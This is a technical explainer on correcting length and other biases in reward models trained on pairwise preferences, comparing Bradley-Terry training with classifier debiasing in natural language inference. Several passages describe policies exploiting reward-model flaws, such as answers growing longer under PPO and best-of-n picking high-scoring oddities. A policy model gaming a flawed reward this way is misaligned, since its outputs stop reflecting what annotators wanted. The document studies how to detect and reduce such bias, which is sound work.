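# Correcting bias in reward models trained on pairwise preferences, and how the methods differ from classifier debiasing

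## Background: single-label classifiers, preference pairs and dataset bias

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a numerical score to a response to a given prompt. Developers usually train it on comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes that response's score above the other's. Developers then train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, or use the scores to filter its outputs. If annotators tended to pick responses that were longer or had more bold text, the reward model can learn to score length or bold text instead of the quality the annotators had in mind. Debiasing a reward model means making its scores depend less on such features while keeping the rest of what it learned.

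Many of the methods for correcting bias in reward models were first developed to debias classifiers that assign one label to each input. The two problems look almost the same when written down, so it is easy to apply a classifier method to a reward model without noticing that the method's meaning has changed.

### One input, one label

Natural language inference (NLI) is a standard classification task in language processing. Given two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, a classifier must choose one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "neutral" that it might be true, and "contradiction" that it is definitely false. SNLI is a data set of about 550,000 such pairs. In one example, the premise describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that at least three people are on the dock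 is an entailment, the hypothesis that she sells the sticks to provide for her family is neutral, and the hypothesis that she takes no money for them is a contradiction.

For each input the classifier computes three numbers, one per label. The softmax function turns these numbers z₁, z₂, z₃ into probabilities:

p(label k) = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

The cross-entropy loss is −log p(correct label). It is near zero when the classifier puts almost all its probability on the correct label and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

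Crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses. For each premise, they had to write one sentence per label, and they fell into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than guessing, but it labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On the matched test set of MultiNLI, a later data set with more varied text, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten data sets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, including SNLI, where it scored 69.0%, but not on the other four.

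Words such as "nobody" and "never" were clues to contradiction, because negating the premise is a quick way to contradict it. Length was also a clue. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long, with a median of 9 tokens (roughly words), while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Full NLI models, which saw the premise, relied on these clues too. The strongest of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, but 72.7% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

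*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same hypothesis-only bias in hypotheses written by language models as in earlier ones written by crowd workers.

Dataset bias here means a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere. A bias feature carries such a pattern, but the designer does not want the model to reward it for its own sake. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, every example can be correct on its own. The bias comes from how the examples are distributed, and some of the patterns are partly legitimate. For example, the word "animal" predicts entailment in SNLI, and inferring "animal" from "dog" is valid.

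Three families of methods are meant to stop a classifier from learning such patterns. The first two start from a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the bias features alone. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) explains both clearly.

- Product of experts multiplies the main model's probabilities by those of the bias-only model during training, so that the main model gains little from repeating the bias, and then uses the main model alone.
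- Reweighting gives less weight to the examples that the bias-only model already gets right.
- Causal and counterfactual methods change the data or the objective so that the prediction follows the features that ought to matter and stays put when only the bias feature changes.

### Two responses, one preference

A training example for a reward model has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, which adds a small linear layer to a language model. This layer maps the model's internal state at the last token to a single number, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response. The network runs once on each response, with the same weights, and training compares the two numbers.

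The comparison follows a model of paired judgements that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability equal to i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of a response is exp(r), this becomes

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and the Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

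loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. Suppose the model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The reward gap is 0.8, the probability σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the gap would be −0.8, the probability about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4.

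A single reward score therefore has no fixed meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effect, and should not treat its raw score as an absolute measure of value. It also describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. This is correct, since the Bradley-Terry probability is a softmax over two scores and the loss is cross-entropy, and it is why the classifier methods look as though they should transfer directly.

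The two settings differ in where the two numbers come from and what the label attaches to. An NLI hypothesis has its own label, given its premise, whereas a preference label belongs to a pair of responses. A 300-word answer can be chosen in one comparison and rejected in the next, depending on the other response. Being long therefore cannot predict the label in the way that "nobody" predicts contradiction, but being longer than the other response can. The relevant quantity is the feature gap, which is the feature's value in the chosen response minus its value in the rejected one.

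| | NLI classifier | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | Premise and hypothesis | Prompt, chosen response, rejected response |
| Label | One of three classes | Which of the two responses won |
| Output | Three numbers for one input | One number per response, from two runs of the same network |
| Loss | −log p(correct label) | −log σ(reward gap) |
| Use after training | Predict labels for new inputs | Score single responses, to train a policy or select its outputs |

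### What the score is for

The last row of the table matters for debiasing because developers use a reward model to improve the outputs of a language model, called the policy. They either train the policy to obtain high reward or select its high-reward outputs. They use the score in three main ways.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-n selection leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest score is selected. A large n is a hard test of a reward model because rare oddities are more likely to appear in at least one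 response, and that response is selected if the reward model scores it highest. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tests its reward model with increasing n for this reason.

The remaining route is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with a loss of the same logistic form. The loss replaces the learned score with a measure of how much more probable each response is under the policy than under the starting model. DPO needs no reward model during training, but its data often comes from one. The policy generates several responses, and the reward model's scores determine which is labelled "chosen" and which "rejected".

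Real systems combine these methods. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its social chat models over 15 versions with reinforcement learning, DPO and a form of best-of-n that trains on the selected responses.

In all three routes, the reward model scores text it was not trained on. A biased NLI classifier does badly on a test set built so that the cues it learned no longer predict the label. A reward model can do badly without anyone building such a test set, because optimisation moves the policy towards whatever text scores highly.

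### Scalar reward models and pairwise rankers

The scalar reward model discussed so far scores each response separately. A pairwise ranker reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs which response is better, without scoring either one individually. Many authors call the scalar model "pointwise" and the ranker "pairwise", which is confusing because both usually train on pairs. *PaTaRM* (2025) notes that a Bradley-Terry model trains on pairs but scores single responses when in use.

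A ranker is more flexible than a model that assigns scalar scores. Scalar scores put all the responses to a prompt in a single order, whereas a ranker can represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) chose a ranker for their work on robust reward models, citing earlier evidence that rankers predict preferences better.

But comparing responses in pairs takes more compute than scoring them individually. A scalar model needs 16 runs to score 16 responses, while a ranker needs 120 to compare every pair, or 240 if each pair is run in both orders. Order matters because a ranker's preference can reverse when the two responses swap places. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on reward models for image generation, gives both compute and order sensitivity as reasons to prefer single scores when training a policy. Nie and colleagues at Meta trained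 one model of each kind, using the scalar model to guide reinforcement learning and the ranker only to compute win rates at evaluation.

Which debiasing arguments apply depends on whether the reward model is a scalar model or a ranker. In a scalar model, the loss depends on the difference between two separate scores, so anything that adds equally to both cancels out. A ranker's output need not take that form, so this cancellation is not guaranteed. A ranker can also learn to favour whichever response comes first, which a scalar model cannot do because it scores each response separately. Liu and colleagues shuffle the order of responses in training to counter this bias. Results from rankers, including theirs, are evidence about scalar reward models only to the extent that the mechanism behind them does not depend on reading the two responses together.

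### Length as the running example

Developers worry about many bias features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text among them. Length is the most studied and the easiest to measure.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the longer response was chosen in three preference data sets. The rate was 55.7% in WebGPT (answers to open questions, with human labels), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers, labelled by upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (dialogue, with synthetic labels). A pair is bias-aligned if the bias feature, here length, points to the chosen response, and bias-conflicting if it points to the rejected one. The imbalance is modest compared with the 50% expected by chance, and far smaller than the lead of the hypothesis-only classifiers.

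After PPO against a learned reward model, average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT, the policy trained this way won 56% of comparisons with the starting model, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the two policies won 64% and 63%. The judges were simulated annotators, which may themselves favour length. That cannot fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model produced even longer WebGPT answers but won only 48% of comparisons.

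Length is a less clear-cut example of bias than "nobody" in an NLI hypothesis, because longer answers are sometimes better, as when an explanation includes a worked example. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be legitimate to optimise where it reflects more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) goes further and, drawing on earlier measurements, treats part of the correlation between reward and length as irreducible. It also cites a finding that an uncorrected reward model's scores rise little with length beyond roughly 100 tokens, which fits the idea that each extra word tends to add less information.

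So a reward model whose scores have no correlation with length is probably wrong too. The practical aim is closer to the one Nie and colleagues give for filtering out pairs with certain length differences before training. Length may correlate with quality, but it should not be the main driver of the preference. How much of the correlation to remove is a judgement about the task and cannot be determined from the preference labels alone.

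## Work out which features the pairwise loss can see

How much a reward model comes to reward length depends on how length enters the Bradley-Terry loss, and the only quantity in that loss is the reward gap. To find out which features affect the gap, suppose that the score is a weighted sum of features plus two other terms:

r(x, y) = w₁f₁(x, y) + w₂f₂(x, y) + … + c(x) + b

Each f is a feature of the response, such as its length in hundreds of words, and each w is a learned weight. The term c(x) depends only on the prompt. For example, a model might give higher scores to every answer about cooking. The intercept b is a constant added to every score.

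Now subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. Both responses answer the same prompt, so c(x) appears in both scores and cancels, and so does b. What remains is

reward gap = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …

where each Δ is a feature gap. A feature with the same value in both responses has a gap of zero, so it drops out too, whatever its weight.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces this set-up to a 1973 version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which each competitor's strength is a weighted sum of its characteristics. Fitting that model means running a logistic regression on the differences between two competitors' characteristics. Unlike most logistic regressions, this one has no intercept, because swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of the reward gap.

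Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The slope of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), and the reward gap changes by Δₖ for each unit of wₖ. The gradient for wₖ is therefore −(1 − σ(reward gap)) × Δₖ, and a step against the gradient with learning rate η gives

change in wₖ = η × (1 − σ(reward gap)) × Δₖ

The factor 1 − σ(reward gap) is the residual, the probability the model still gives to the wrong outcome. The residual is the same for every feature of a pair, so within a pair the updates differ only because the feature gaps differ.

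The formula also holds exactly in the last layer of a real reward model, where the features are the entries of the language model's final internal state. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives it there as part of an argument for rescaling the pairs. DPO has a counterpart, which *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) gives for a simple class of policies. A term for the prompt cancels, leaving only the feature gaps.

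### A worked pair

In an example pair, the chosen response has quality 3 and the rejected one quality 2, on the annotators' implicit scale. The chosen response is 300 words long and the rejected one 100. Both are polite. The weights for quality and length are both 0.5, and the learning rate is 1.

| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Feature gap | Part of the reward gap | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
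| Quality | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.18 |
| Length (hundreds of words) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | +0.36 |
| Politeness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward gap is 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the residual is about 0.18, and multiplying it by each feature gap gives the last column. The length weight grows twice as fast as the quality weight, although the annotators may have chosen the response for its quality alone. We can't tell from the label whether quality or length drove their choice. Politeness gets no update, whatever its weight, because its feature gap is zero.

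The factor of two depends on the units. If the example had measured length in single words, the gap would have been 200 and the update far larger for the same pair. A neural network has no units of this kind, but a feature likewise gets large updates if the network's internal state represents it with large differences.

If the lengths are reversed, so that the better response has 100 words and the worse one 300, the pair is bias-conflicting and the reward gap is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. The model ranks the pair wrongly, the residual rises to 0.62, and the updates are +0.62 for quality and −1.24 for length. At these weights, one bias-conflicting pair cancels the length update from about 3.4 bias-aligned pairs.

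The length weight does not grow forever just because most pairs favour the longer response. If the weights settle, they do so where, for every feature, the residual times the feature gap averages zero over the training pairs. That point depends on the size and direction of the length gaps, and on how much of the preference the other features already explain. These are all properties of the source of the pairs, so, as Moya and colleagues note, collecting more pairs from the same source does not remove the reliance on length.

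### The same feature in a softmax classifier

In the softmax classifier for natural language inference, each class has its own weight for each feature. If a feature has value f in an input, one training step on that input changes the correct class's weight for the feature by η × (1 − p(correct class)) × f and every other class's weight by −η × p(that class) × f. Here f appears where the pairwise update has the feature gap.

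Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", so that f = 1, and the classifier gives probability 0.5 to contradiction, 0.3 to neutral and 0.2 to entailment. If contradiction is correct, the contradiction weight for "nobody" rises by 0.5, and the neutral and entailment weights fall by 0.3 and 0.2. If the word occurs in every contradiction in the data set, every contradiction raises the contradiction weight. Each example has only one hypothesis, so there is no "nobody" in a second hypothesis to cancel the first.

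In pairwise training, a word that occurs in every chosen response has no effect on its own weight if it occurs just as often in the paired rejected response. Someone who counts features to look for bias and finds that 90% of chosen responses are polite therefore can't tell what the reward model will learn about politeness without also knowing how polite the rejected responses are.

Softmax also cancels any amount added equally to all three of an input's numbers, so these numbers contain an arbitrary constant for each input. This causes no trouble in a classifier, because its users read the probabilities, which don't depend on the constant. But users of a reward model read the raw score, which still contains an arbitrary constant.

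### Shared features that still matter

The cancellation is exact only for features that contribute to the score additively. Suppose the score also includes a term v × politeness × length, so that length can count for more in a polite response. This term adds v × (3 − 1) = 2v to the reward gap if both responses in the worked pair are polite, and nothing if neither is. The politeness gap is zero in both cases, but politeness changes how much length counts, and training updates v whenever both responses are polite and their lengths differ.

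The prompt can also change how much a feature counts. A reward model may learn to give length a lot of weight when the task is to write an essay and little when it is to give a date. Designers often want this, since some of the correlation between length and quality is legitimate. Through this weighting, the prompt can strongly affect the score even though the prompt-only term has no effect on the loss.

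A neural network complicates this further because many features share the parameters in its earlier layers. A training step that makes the network score long responses higher may also shift its scores for polite ones, even if no training pair differed in politeness. The zero in the last column of the table therefore holds only for a linear model with named features. In a network, it is only a reason to expect that the data have little direct control over how the feature affects the score.

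### Weights that the data leave alone

If the politeness gap is zero in every training pair, the linear model's politeness weight stays at its starting value unless the developer also penalises large weights. For a reward model, the starting point comes from pretraining.

Suppose the starting weight for politeness is −1. Leaving out the prompt-only term and the intercept, the 300-word response in the worked pair scores 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.0, and a rude version of equal quality and length scores 3.0. This weight does no harm as long as every pair matches on politeness, but a policy can produce both versions. Best-of-n selection would pick the rude one, and reinforcement learning would make rudeness more likely. The problem would not lower accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, because politeness cancels there too.

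Reweighting the existing pairs cannot fix this, because a feature gap of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. The developer has to add pairs in which the feature differs, or add a loss term that depends on more than the reward gap.

There is good evidence that preference data leave much of a real reward model's behaviour undetermined. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each set were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, for example, their mean accuracy on a dialogue task was 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points.

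The reward models disagreed much more when choosing among a policy's outputs. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, on both the dialogue task and a summarisation task. A reward model's top picks also scored clearly lower under reward models with other pretraining seeds than under those that shared its seed. On the summarisation task, agreement between reward models fell further as reinforcement learning proceeded. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the preference annotations underspecify the reward model outside the data it trained on. They do not trace the disagreements to particular features, so the experiment is consistent with the account of unconstrained weights but does not prove it.

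Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, come closer to naming a feature. They asked reward models to score every token in their vocabulary as a one-word answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma tend to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama tend to favour words about individual achievement and freedom. To isolate the effect of the base model, they trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, using the Bradley-Terry loss and the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the two narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing.

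In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the difference shrank as the number of pairs grew, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. A weight with no feature gap would not have moved, so these pairs must have constrained the preference at least weakly, either directly or through parameters it shares with other features. But models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A large preference data set therefore does not guarantee that an inherited preference is gone. Christian and colleagues also tested only a narrow kind of response, so other inherited preferences may need even more data.

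### One free constant per prompt

The prompt-only term is a special case of a quantity that the data cannot determine. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that adding any function C(x) of the prompt to a reward model r(x, y) leaves its Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so even unlimited preference pairs could not distinguish the two models. Statisticians say that such data identify the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

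The original Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item its own score, has the same property in a simpler form. If comparisons connect all the items, one constant can be added to every score without changing the model's predictions, and a convention fixes that constant. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. If one group of items is never compared with another, the relative level of the two groups is also undetermined. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) mentions this condition when discussing whether the scores are identifiable. When every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, each prompt's responses form such a group, so 10,000 prompts leave 10,000 free constants.

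Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a more general result, for agents that act over many steps and collect a reward at each. A human compares whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and prefers the one with the higher total reward with a Bradley-Terry probability. Unlimited comparisons of this kind leave the reward function free in two respects. Rewards for steps that no permitted trajectory can reach may take any value. The reward function may also change by "potential shaping", which adds

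γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is a function of the state. Over a whole trajectory, each step's first term cancels the next step's second term once discounting is applied. Only −Φ(starting state) is left.

Their theorem requires Φ to have the same value at every starting state, because the human also compares trajectories that start in different places. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the starting state. Preference data normally pair responses to the same prompt, so Φ can differ between prompts without affecting any comparison, and −Φ(prompt) is the free function C(x). The rewards of responses unlike any in the training pairs roughly correspond to the rewards of unreachable steps. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of every possible trajectory, which no preference data set provides, so a real reward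 model has much more freedom than these two exceptions allow.

Skalse and colleagues also consider an ambiguity harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. By this criterion, C(x) is harmless in best-of-n selection, because all n responses share a prompt and adding C(x) doesn't change their order. It is also harmless in reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The best policy under that objective makes each response's probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Adding C(x) multiplies this product by the same factor for every response to a prompt, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one.

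It does matter when someone compares scores across prompts. A developer who keeps every response that scores above 2 may keep responses to some prompts and discard responses to others with no basis in the preference data. The same problem affects any bias check that pools raw scores across prompts. If scores are high for prompts that need long answers, score and length will correlate, even if length has no effect on the score within each prompt.

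Eisenstein and colleagues met the problem when they combined several reward models into an ensemble. Taking the median or the minimum of the models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They added a small penalty to the loss:

η × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))², where η here is a small positive constant

The penalty pulls the two scores towards values on either side of zero. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would move towards 0.4 and −0.4, and the reward gap would stay at 0.8. This sets a convention for where zero lies, but gives no information about which prompts deserve higher scores.

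The penalty also changes which features receive updates. Its gradient depends on the sum of a feature's two values, so shared features do not cancel. In the worked pair, with a politeness weight and intercept of zero, the scores are 3.0 and 1.5. With η = 0.01, the penalty alone lowers the politeness weight by 0.18, as much as the Bradley-Terry loss raises the quality weight. An intercept would eventually offset most of this effect, but anyone who relies on shared features cancelling should check whether the training code includes such a penalty.

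### Labelling each response as good or bad

A developer can also split each pair and treat the chosen response as a "good" example and the rejected one as a "bad" example. A binary classifier then learns to give good responses positive scores and bad ones negative scores, with the loss −log σ(r(chosen)) − log σ(−r(rejected)). Each weight now changes by

η × [(1 − σ(r(chosen))) × f(chosen) − σ(r(rejected)) × f(rejected)]

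A classifier has two residuals per pair, where the pairwise loss has one, so the updates to a shared feature's weight cancel only if the residuals are equal in size. In the worked pair, with a politeness weight of 0 and an intercept of −2, the chosen response scores 1.0 and the rejected one −0.5, so the residuals are 0.27 and 0.38. The quality weight rises by 0.05 and the length weight by 0.43. The politeness weight and the intercept, which the pairwise loss left unchanged, each fall by 0.11. The classifier has to place both responses on the correct side of zero, so it adjusts the weight of every feature present.

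As long as each prompt contributes one good and one bad response, the prompt's topic alone cannot predict the label. Feedback on single answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, isn't balanced this way. If users approve of most answers to easy questions, the reward model can learn to give high scores to easy questions, which is the same kind of problem the NLI classifier has. Single labels do, however, fix the level of the score, so Eisenstein and colleagues needed no centring penalty for the reward models they trained on single labels of factual consistency.

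Sun and colleagues argue for the classifier. They point out that a reward model used for selection only needs to put responses in the correct order, so the size of the gaps between scores does not matter. They also relate the classifier's score to the Bradley-Terry reward by showing that, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a response beats a randomly drawn opponent are at least its reward minus a constant. A better response also wins more often against a fixed pool of opponents, so the order is correct. But if each response competes only with others to the same prompt, both the pool and the constant change from prompt to prompt. The classifier's score then measures how good a response is compared with others to its prompt, and a fairly good answer can get a low score because its rivals were excellent.

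The classifiers did better overall in their experiments. The researchers trained small reward models on fixed numerical representations of the text, using prompts from two data sets on helpfulness and harmlessness and responses from six language models. Existing "golden" reward models supplied the preference labels in place of people. The researchers then selected the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and measured the gain in golden reward. The classifiers generally gained more than the Bradley-Terry models, and lost less as the rate of wrong labels rose, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. These experiments don't measure how much either kind of model depends on a bias feature. A classifier could gain more golden reward and still rely more on length, particularly if the golden model rewards length too.

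### Comparing responses to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry loss does not require the two responses to share a prompt. If they answer prompts x₁ and x₂, the reward gap becomes

w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + c(x₁) − c(x₂)

The intercept still cancels, but the prompt-only term does not, so training can now adjust it. If enough of these comparisons connect all the prompts, only one free constant remains.

Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses across prompts because it makes labels more accurate. They assume that an annotator is more likely to be correct when the two responses differ more in true reward, and two responses from one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good. In one of their calculations, where the spread of rewards within a prompt is small relative to the annotator's skill, only 67.5% of labels are correct. With ten times the variance, 84.3% are correct.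 Pairing across prompts adds the differences between prompts to the differences within them. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, this cannot lower average label accuracy. However, their bound on the error in estimated reward gaps weakens when the responses are far apart in reward, because the preference probability is then close to 0 or 1.

In their experiments with 40,000 labels from the golden models, cross-prompt pairs gave better reward models than same-prompt pairs. To find out why, they generated ten responses per prompt and built two artificial data sets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses and the other pairing the best with the worst. Cross-prompt comparison helped greatly when the responses in the same-prompt pairs were similar in quality. It helped less when they were far apart, but did no evident harm. Randomly drawn pairs resembled the pairs of similar quality,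 so there may be room to improve ordinary preference data.

We can be less confident that these results hold for human labels. A golden model scores every response, so any two can be compared, but a person has no obvious standard for deciding whether a good recipe is better than a good proof. And if the golden model was trained on same-prompt pairs, its scores contain an arbitrary C(x), which affects the cross-prompt labels.

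Comparing responses to different prompts can also add to length bias. A history question may need a 300-word answer and a sum a 20-word one. Between two answers to the same question, the required length largely cancels, and the length gap reflects how the responses differ. Between an answer to the history question and an answer to the sum, the gap is 280 words, nearly all of it due to the prompts. If annotators tend to prefer the history answers for any reason, such as finding them more interesting, the length weight will rise. A developer whose main worry is length would lose a control that same-prompt pairs provide automatically.

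## Measure the bias in the pairs and in the trained model

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on feature gaps, so a developer who suspects a bias should first measure the gaps in the preference pairs. This takes very little effort and requires no training. It doesn't show what the reward model learned from the gaps, though, so the developer also needs to test the trained model.

### Gap statistics

For each candidate feature, the developer computes the feature gap in every pair, then records the share of pairs in which the chosen response has more of the feature, the mean gap, and the standard deviation of the gaps. The developer counts pairs with a gap of zero separately because they neither raise nor lower the feature's weight.

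The share of pairs with a longer chosen response and the mean length gap can indicate opposite biases. Suppose the chosen response is 20 words longer in six pairs out of ten and 100 words shorter in the other four. The share is 60%, but the mean gap is −28 words. A linear reward model with all its weights at zero has a residual of 0.5 on every pair. Its first step over the whole data set changes the length weight by η × 0.5 × the mean gap, so the model would start by penalising length.

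The spread affects how large the weight becomes. If length is the only feature and its effect stays small, the weight settles near

w ≈ 2 × mean gap / mean squared gap

where the mean squared gap is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. (The formula follows from the condition that the residual times the gap averages zero, with σ(z) replaced by its straight-line approximation 1/2 + z/4.) With a mean gap of 20 words and a standard deviation of 100, w is about 0.0038 per word, so an extra 100 words adds about 0.38 to the score. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 400, an extra 100 words adds only about 0.025.

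### From a mild imbalance to a strong correlation

Singhal and colleagues studied three data sets in which the longer response won between 56% and 63% of the time. To test whether reward models also favored length, they sampled eight responses to each prompt and computed the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight. This keeps the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards from affecting the correlation.

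They also trained reward models on balanced data. They sorted pairs into 10-token bins by length difference and dropped pairs from the larger side until, for example, the chosen response was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Standard reward model: accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
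| Standard reward model: length correlation | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| After balancing: accuracy | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| After balancing: length correlation | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

WebGPT has the smallest imbalance but the strongest correlation, so the imbalance alone is a poor predictor of how biased the reward model will be. The correlation is probably strong because the model learned little else from the WebGPT pairs, as its 61.5% accuracy suggests.

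Singhal and colleagues found more evidence for this by tracking the reward gap of each training pair over several epochs (passes through the data). Most gaps stayed near zero. Where the model became confident, it mostly favoured the longer response, including in the great majority of its confident mistakes. They suggest that reward models may rely too heavily on a small set of easy pairs in which length happens to predict the preferred response. Developers can repeat the check by grouping pairs into bands by reward gap and computing how often the longer response won in each band. If that share climbs steadily from the lowest band to the highest, the model's confidence follows length.

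Balancing had mixed results. On WebGPT it removed the correlation, but accuracy fell almost to chance, so the model had learned little to replace length, though it also had fewer pairs to learn from. On Stack the correlation disappeared and the model kept a fair part of its accuracy. A policy trained against this model averaged 148 tokens per answer, against 257 for the standard policy, and beat the standard policy in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD the correlation barely moved. Perhaps the features that distinguish good RLCD responses, such as useful detail, also make them longer, but the experiment doesn't settle this. Perfectly balanced gap statistics therefore do not guarantee a reward model whose scores are unrelated to length.

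In the same paper, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of a policy's improvement comes from length. They grouped responses from before and after PPO into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward rose within each bucket. On WebGPT, gains within buckets accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward, and nearly all the rest came from longer responses. Gains within buckets accounted for 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where responses were already close to the length limit.

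### A bias-only model without an intercept

The baseline for the hypothesis-only classifiers was always guessing the most common label, but that baseline isn't useful for preference pairs. Many data sets store the chosen response first, so always guessing that the first response wins would be right every time, but only because of the storage order. A single response also has no label of its own to predict.

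The replacement is a logistic regression on the gaps in the bias features alone:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(β₁Δ₁ + β₂Δ₂ + …)

Like the linear reward model, the regression must not have an intercept. If the chosen response always came first, a regression with an intercept could reach 100% accuracy by making the intercept very large and giving every feature zero weight. Without an intercept, a model with no useful features gives each response a probability of 0.5, so the baseline accuracy is 50%. Some regression software rejects data with only one label. In that case, the developer can swap the responses in a random half of the pairs, reversing both the label and the signs of the gaps.

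With length as its only feature, this model always picks the longer response or always the shorter one. Its accuracy is then the share of pairs in which the longer response was preferred, or one minus that share, which adds nothing to the gap statistics. The model becomes useful when it combines several features, such as length, bold text and lists, that may each predict little alone. It can also represent effects that level off if the developer replaces length with its logarithm, or with a separate indicator for each range of lengths, and gives the model the difference between the two responses' values.

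The accuracy should come from a large enough set of held-out pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 56% is clearly above chance but 52% is not.

Comparing the bias-only model's accuracy with the full reward model's is also useful. On WebGPT, the trained reward model is only about six points more accurate than always picking the longer response, while on RLCD the difference is 17 points. But a reward model can still be biased when the bias-only model barely beats 50%, as the WebGPT correlation of 0.72 shows. Another check, which Gururangan and colleagues used for NLI, is to measure the reward model's accuracy separately on the held-out pairs that the bias-only model gets right and on those it gets wrong. If the reward model does much worse on the second group, it is probably relying on the same features as the bias-only model.

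### The same pair under another prompt

A bias-only model covers only the features someone thought to list. To find others, the developer can keep the two responses, replace their prompt with an unrelated one and score them again. This is the nearest equivalent to hiding the premise from an NLI model. If the reward model preferred a response because it answered the original question better, most of the reward gap should disappear, since neither response answers the new one.

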